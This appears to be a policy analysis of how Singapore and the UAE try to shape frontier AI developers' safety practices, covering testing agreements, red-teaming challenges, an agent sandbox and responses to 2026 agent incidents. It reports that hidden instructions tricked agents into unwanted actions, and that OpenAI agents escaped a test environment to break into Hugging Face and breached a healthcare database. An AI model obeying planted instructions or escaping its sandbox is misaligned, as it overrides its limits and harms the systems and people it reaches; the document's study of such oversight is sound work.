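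To place a case at level six, an evaluator needs to know which version the testers examined, what they found, what the company changed and whether it had already planned the change. She should also ask whether the company changed the model or only a filter around it, because retraining affects every product built on the new model, while a filter may protect only the company's own chatbot.

### The agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

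IMDA and Microsoft signed their memorandum on 12 June 2026. They agreed to work together on ways of testing AI models, including how safely the models work in different languages, and to exchange information on good practice and governance. Lee described the aim as exploring ways for Singapore to get access to frontier models for testing, which does not mean Singapore has that access.

The memorandum followed widespread alarm about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find unknown software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic had given it only to selected firms. IMDA approved of this and argued that earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences.

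Microsoft was a slightly odd partner for this purpose, since the model that had raised concern belonged to Anthropic. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft was not a leading frontier developer, but pointed out that it has its own MAI models and sells access to OpenAI and Anthropic models through its cloud service. If Singapore found a fault in an MAI model, Microsoft could retrain it, but it could only pass on a complaint about Claude to Anthropic.

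Microsoft has similar agreements with the British and American institutes. This should help the three countries compare methods, but it will make it harder to show later that any one institute influenced Microsoft. If Microsoft improved an MAI model's safeguards in Malay, an evaluator would have to find out which institute had reported the problem and whether Microsoft already knew about it.

Anthropic signed its memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry on 14 October 2026, at the opening of its Singapore office. It plans to exchange technical knowledge with Singapore's testing bodies about evaluating models, setting test standards and responding to incidents, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also offered help with skills and data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude.

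On the same day, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models. IMDA had argued for early access four months before. Sellitto added that any organisation could apply to the company's cyber verification programme, Koh reported. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann said at the opening that nobody really knows the capabilities of a newly trained model. That is a good argument for testing before release, which the memorandum does not appear to provide.

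Singapore's testers know a good deal about how applications fail, so Anthropic may still learn from the exchanges about problems that testing the model alone would miss. For now, the agreement is a promise of joint work, so it belongs at level three.

It is also unclear whether Singapore's testing record earned it the agreement. Mann praised the country's "long track record of investment in model testing and evaluation". But Anthropic also signed a safety memorandum with South Korea's science ministry when it opened its Seoul office in June (Anthropic, 2026), and one with Japan's AI Safety Institute around the opening of its Tokyo office. Anthropic seems to sign safety agreements as a normal part of opening an office in an Asian capital. An evaluator could compare the three texts for terms that only Singapore obtained, which would be better evidence than praise at a launch event.

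### Singapore as investor and customer

Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025, in a US$13 billion funding round, and led a US$30 billion round in February 2026. Those amounts are totals for all investors and do not show the size of GIC's stake. Koh describes the fund as one of Anthropic's major backers.

The government is also a customer. More than 1,500 officers at its technology agency, GovTech, use Claude Code to build and maintain public digital services. According to Anthropic's own figures, Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in Claude use relative to population.

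As in the UAE, financial ties make the state's influence on a developer hard to judge. If Anthropic changed something at Singapore's request, it might be responding to test results or pleasing an investor and customer. The stake also gives the Singaporean state a reason to keep quiet about a serious fault, particularly before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at up to US$2 trillion. Nothing suggests that GIC has interfered with a test. Singapore could reduce the doubt by disclosing the stake in every report on Claude and having a foreign institute repeat the most important tests.

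It should also settle in advance who decides what to publish. According to Constantin, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside reviewers could publish. A developer can fairly ask to delay publication of an attack's details until it has fixed the weakness, but it should not be able to veto the conclusion that the weakness existed.

### OpenAI and Google

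OpenAI's May 2026 memorandum with Singapore has little to do with testing. According to MDDI, it aims to support applied AI innovation, train people, and make AI accessible to citizens, companies and public bodies. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million, and Constantin reports that the company's new applied AI laboratory, the first outside the United States, comes with about 200 jobs.

Google's National AI Partnership with Singapore, which EDB reported alongside the OpenAI agreement, includes the aim of "a secure and trusted ecosystem". That could equally mean testing, fraud prevention or staff training. Neither agreement should be placed above level three unless the partners name a model and a test.

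Counting memoranda can be a misleading way to check whether developers changed their practices. OpenAI's agreement with Singapore, for example, came with a large sum of money, but its stated aims would not require OpenAI to show anyone a test result. A good reputation for AI safety may have helped Singapore attract the laboratory, but so may its skilled workers, its customers and its position in the region.

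### The red teaming challenge

Singapore published the results of its multilingual red teaming challenge in February 2025. The organisers wanted to know how language models behave in the languages and cultures of the Asia-Pacific region, and whether the models' safeguards still work there. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, they also wanted a consistent method that other countries could use, since no single organisation has all the necessary knowledge.

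Local participants are important in such a test because translation alone misses a lot. A model may refuse to repeat an insult in English but accept the same idea when the user phrases it as a local joke. An outsider might not recognise the answer as offensive, and an automatic grader could easily miss it too.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' summary describes the purpose of the exercise but does not mention any fixes by developers. Any later improvement would be hard to attribute to the challenge, because models generally improve from one version to the next.

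In an invented example, a model gives biased answers to 12% of Thai prompts before a challenge, and its successor does so for 5%. In Swahili, which the challenge did not cover, the rate falls from 13% to 7%. The rate fell by seven points in Thai and six in Swahili, so the challenge might account for one point of the improvement in Thai. With 300 prompts in each of the four tests, the margin of error on that one point would be about 6.5 points either way. Reducing the margin to one point would take almost 13,000 prompts per test.

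A much cheaper method is to tell the developer about only some of the failures. The organisers could take 200 prompts on which the model failed, choose 100 at random to report, and keep the rest secret until the next version appears. If the new model fails on 20 of the reported prompts and 50 of the secret ones, reporting lowered the failure rate by about 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 12.5 percentage points.

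The difference between the reported and secret prompts could understate the effect of reporting, because a developer that used the reports to fix the underlying problem would improve on the secret prompts too. It could also reflect a narrow fix, with the developer just training the model on the reported prompts. The organisers could tell these cases apart by adding new prompts on the same subjects. They should report anything seriously dangerous at once and leave it out of the experiment.

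### Google's agents sandbox

Google and three Singaporean agencies began a joint trial of AI agents in August 2025. The agencies were IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency. The trial lasted about four months, and the partners published the outcome on 20 May 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox*. They tried agents on three kinds of work:

- **Checking government websites.** The agent tested response times, search functions and whether pages were intact. The organisers had planted inactive pages, filler text and wrong web addresses, and the agent found them.
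- **Testing chatbots.** Agents carried out safety tests in several languages and formats before a chatbot went into use. They reduced the manual work considerably but made some errors.
- **Helping with social assistance.** The agent guided applicants or social workers through complicated applications.

The website trial had the best design because the organisers knew where the planted faults were. But readers also need to know how many faults there were and how many fault-free pages the agent flagged, because a useless agent that reported every page as broken would also find every planted fault.

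The chatbot trial may be less impressive than it sounds. In the joint agent tests of July 2025, automatic graders disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases. If the sandbox's agents had a similar problem, an agency could test far more chatbots and still release unsafe ones. The partners would need to publish how often people agreed with the agents before anyone else could rely on the method.

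The trial also showed that hidden instructions could trick an agent into unwanted actions, and that agents working from screenshots had difficulty when accuracy mattered on pages dense with information. The partners recommended human approval before higher-risk actions and later review of reversible actions.

Rajah & Tann Asia's summary does not identify anything Google changed. The screenshot problem would be a good place to look for changes, since the partners suggested adding other ways for an agent to read a page. If a later Google agent had these, an evaluator could ask the engineers whether they had planned them before August 2025.

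The sandbox may have influenced Singapore's guidance more than Google's practices. IMDA took part in the sandbox and published its framework for AI agents in January 2026, soon after the trial should have finished. The framework's controls include human approval for payments and deletions, much like the sandbox's advice on oversight. Google may therefore have helped Singapore write its guidance. That would be a good use of a joint trial, but it wouldn't show that Singapore changed Google's practices.

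### Evidence from system cards

When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities, weaknesses and safety tests. Many developers also have a *safety framework*, which sets out which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. Both documents are good places to look for influence because the developer has to describe its own practice in them.

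The American and British institutes set the standard for comparison. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre, CAISI, had found two security weaknesses in its ChatGPT agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had restructured some of its safeguards because of weaknesses the two institutes found. Both companies identified the outside testers, the weaknesses and the fixes, but these are the companies' own accounts.

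An evaluator who wanted similar evidence for a small state could search the cards for IMDA, AI Verify, Moonshot, the Estonian leaderboard and the Emirati lab, and record what each mention shows the developer did. A developer that runs a Singaporean benchmark has adopted a test. Thanking IMDA shows that the two were in contact, and delaying a model after a bad Singaporean result shows that the developer changed a decision. A rule in a safety framework would be stronger evidence than a single benchmark score because it would also apply to future models.

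Counting mentions would understate Singapore's influence. The British institute has usually tested models before release, so its findings are ready in time for the model's card. Singapore mostly tests applications after the underlying model is on sale, so its findings could appear only in a later card, a software update or advice to customers. Developers may also use public prompts in Asian languages without recording where they came from. Singapore could make its influence easier to trace by giving every reported fault a reference number and asking the developer to cite it when publishing a fix.

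### The UAE's own developers

The UAE has a more direct route because it has domestic developers, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models. An Emirati authority can speak to engineers at either organisation without asking for access to a foreign laboratory.

Both organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories promised to publish how they would assess severe risks and at what point they would consider a risk intolerable. G42 published a safety framework in February 2025.

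G42's framework is evidence that international commitments can affect an Emirati developer. But the British and South Korean governments organised those commitments, so the framework does not show that the UAE's own tests influenced anyone. Similar wording in the policies of G42 and OpenAI would also be weak evidence of such influence, because both companies signed the same text.

Better evidence would start with a result from the new National AI Test and Validation Lab. If the lab found a weakness in a G42 model and G42 delayed the release to fix it, the UAE would have changed a domestic developer's decision. Evidence of influence abroad would also require a foreign developer to adopt the test or the fix and be able to explain why. TII could also influence developers abroad through the models it releases for others to download and build on. Safeguards that it trains into a Falcon model are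 included in the download, although a skilled user can remove them.

The evaluator should look for the same follow-up from both developers: which tests they ran, what thresholds they set, who checked the results and whether they held back any release. Outside checks would help with the conflict of interest that arises when the evaluator tests the country's own developers.

### Who controls early access

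Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release, which is much closer access than Singapore has. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

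The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said Washington had a claim to go first "because they're American companies."

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to certain American organisations. Stan also reports that earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the new request came just after the launch on 22 September of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute could presumably test a model once it was on general sale, but that would be too late to report a fault before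 the public encountered it.

The US government then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the report and noted that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately responded to questions. Anthropic signed its memorandum with Singapore three days later, so the statement that Singapore has no priority access came as the US was apparently becoming more flexible.

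Britain is a close American ally, and Bloomberg calls its institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If Britain can lose early access because of one request from Washington, a smaller country cannot safely build a testing programme around such access. Legal powers do not guarantee access either. The EU's AI Office can request access to frontier models, but Constantin reports that the office has struggled to get it, including for Mythos.

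Singapore's ties with China could be a further difficulty. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, found in July that OpenAI and Google were selling advanced AI to Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Those sales do not show that Singapore's public testers would leak anything. But the openness that makes Singapore attractive as a broker also lets many Chinese companies operate there, which might make an American official more cautious when deciding who may see an unreleased model.

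A small state can work around the problem by supplying tests instead of asking for models. Singapore could give Britain's institute a set of private prompts in Malay and Tamil. If the developer agreed, the institute could run them whenever it had early access to a model and return only the scores. Singapore would not see the model and the developer would not see the prompts unless something went wrong. This would suit countries that already run joint tests.

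Early access also has to leave enough time for testing. Many of the pairs in Singapore's assurance pilot needed two to four weeks, so a developer that provided a model five days before launch would usually get the results after its customers had the product. An agreement on access should therefore state how many days outsiders will have, which tests they may run and the date by which the developer must respond.

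### What moved developers after the agent incidents

The agent incidents of 2026 allow a comparison of different kinds of pressure. In July OpenAI disclosed that, to complete a task, its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. In September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a healthcare database in June.

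A developer's own review is the quickest way to turn an incident into a change. The company has the agent's records, can repeat the task and can alter the agent's training or permissions without waiting for a law. But outsiders depend heavily on what the company decides to publish. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but Australia's prime minister made the breach in his country public. To judge a company's review, an evaluator would need to see the rule that applied before the incident, the new rule and a later test showing that agents follow it.

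The American government obtained the most specific promises. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. On 9 October the government's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Control standards and board reviews were to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

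The accord has no penalties, and its first deadline had not yet passed in early December, so it shows only that the developers agreed to change. Evidence that they have changed should come when they name their auditors and explain what the auditors may inspect. Meanwhile, Washington has other ways to persuade them. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a Senate bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and say it would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

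On 10 November, the Australian government announced six mandatory obligations for frontier developers in response to the database breach. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports that the plan includes a dedicated regulator, rapid incident reporting and independent evaluations. The government expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027, so it is too soon to say how developers will respond. Australia is larger than Singapore but much smaller than the United States, so its law will be a good test of how much a medium-sized market can change developers' practices.

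The developers have also been planning their own standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on common standards with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned body is modelled on an American self-regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. The companies planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

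*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, says SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier promises and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. They did not expect to include Meta and many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations. It also says some people in the industry worried that the largest companies would write rules that kept competitors out.

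Washington influenced the three developers' plan even though it declined to regulate them. According to 李, the companies originally wanted a framework with the US government. The White House considered a joint public and private regulator, but the idea stalled after Meta's and Nvidia's chief executives opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The agent incidents added urgency.

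Britain has used its ability to bring people together. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of ten principles for responsible AI development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations took two months. A small state could organise something similar, and Singapore's 2025 conference on AI safety research came fairly close. But it is easier for developers to sign principles than a test plan, and the evaluator would still have to check afterwards whether they had changed their practices.

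Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for a global independent body to govern AI, and Senior Minister K. Shanmugam asked frontier developers to share information about cyber incidents promptly. Anthropic's reply, given by Sellitto, was that it was committed to sharing such information as quickly as it responsibly could. Sellitto gave no deadline, and the American task force had announced its own reporting demand five days earlier. If Anthropic does report incidents faster, Singapore can claim little credit unless the company gives it something that Washington had not already asked for.

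Singapore's better opportunity may be in auditing. The American accord will create demand for outside auditors, and SAFA plans to accredit them, as Singapore has done for testers since October. Singapore's criteria would need revision, because a firm that can test a hospital chatbot may not be able to inspect how a frontier developer trains a model. But if SAFA adopted some of those criteria, or a developer hired a firm because Singapore had accredited it, a document or contract would provide evidence of Singapore's influence.
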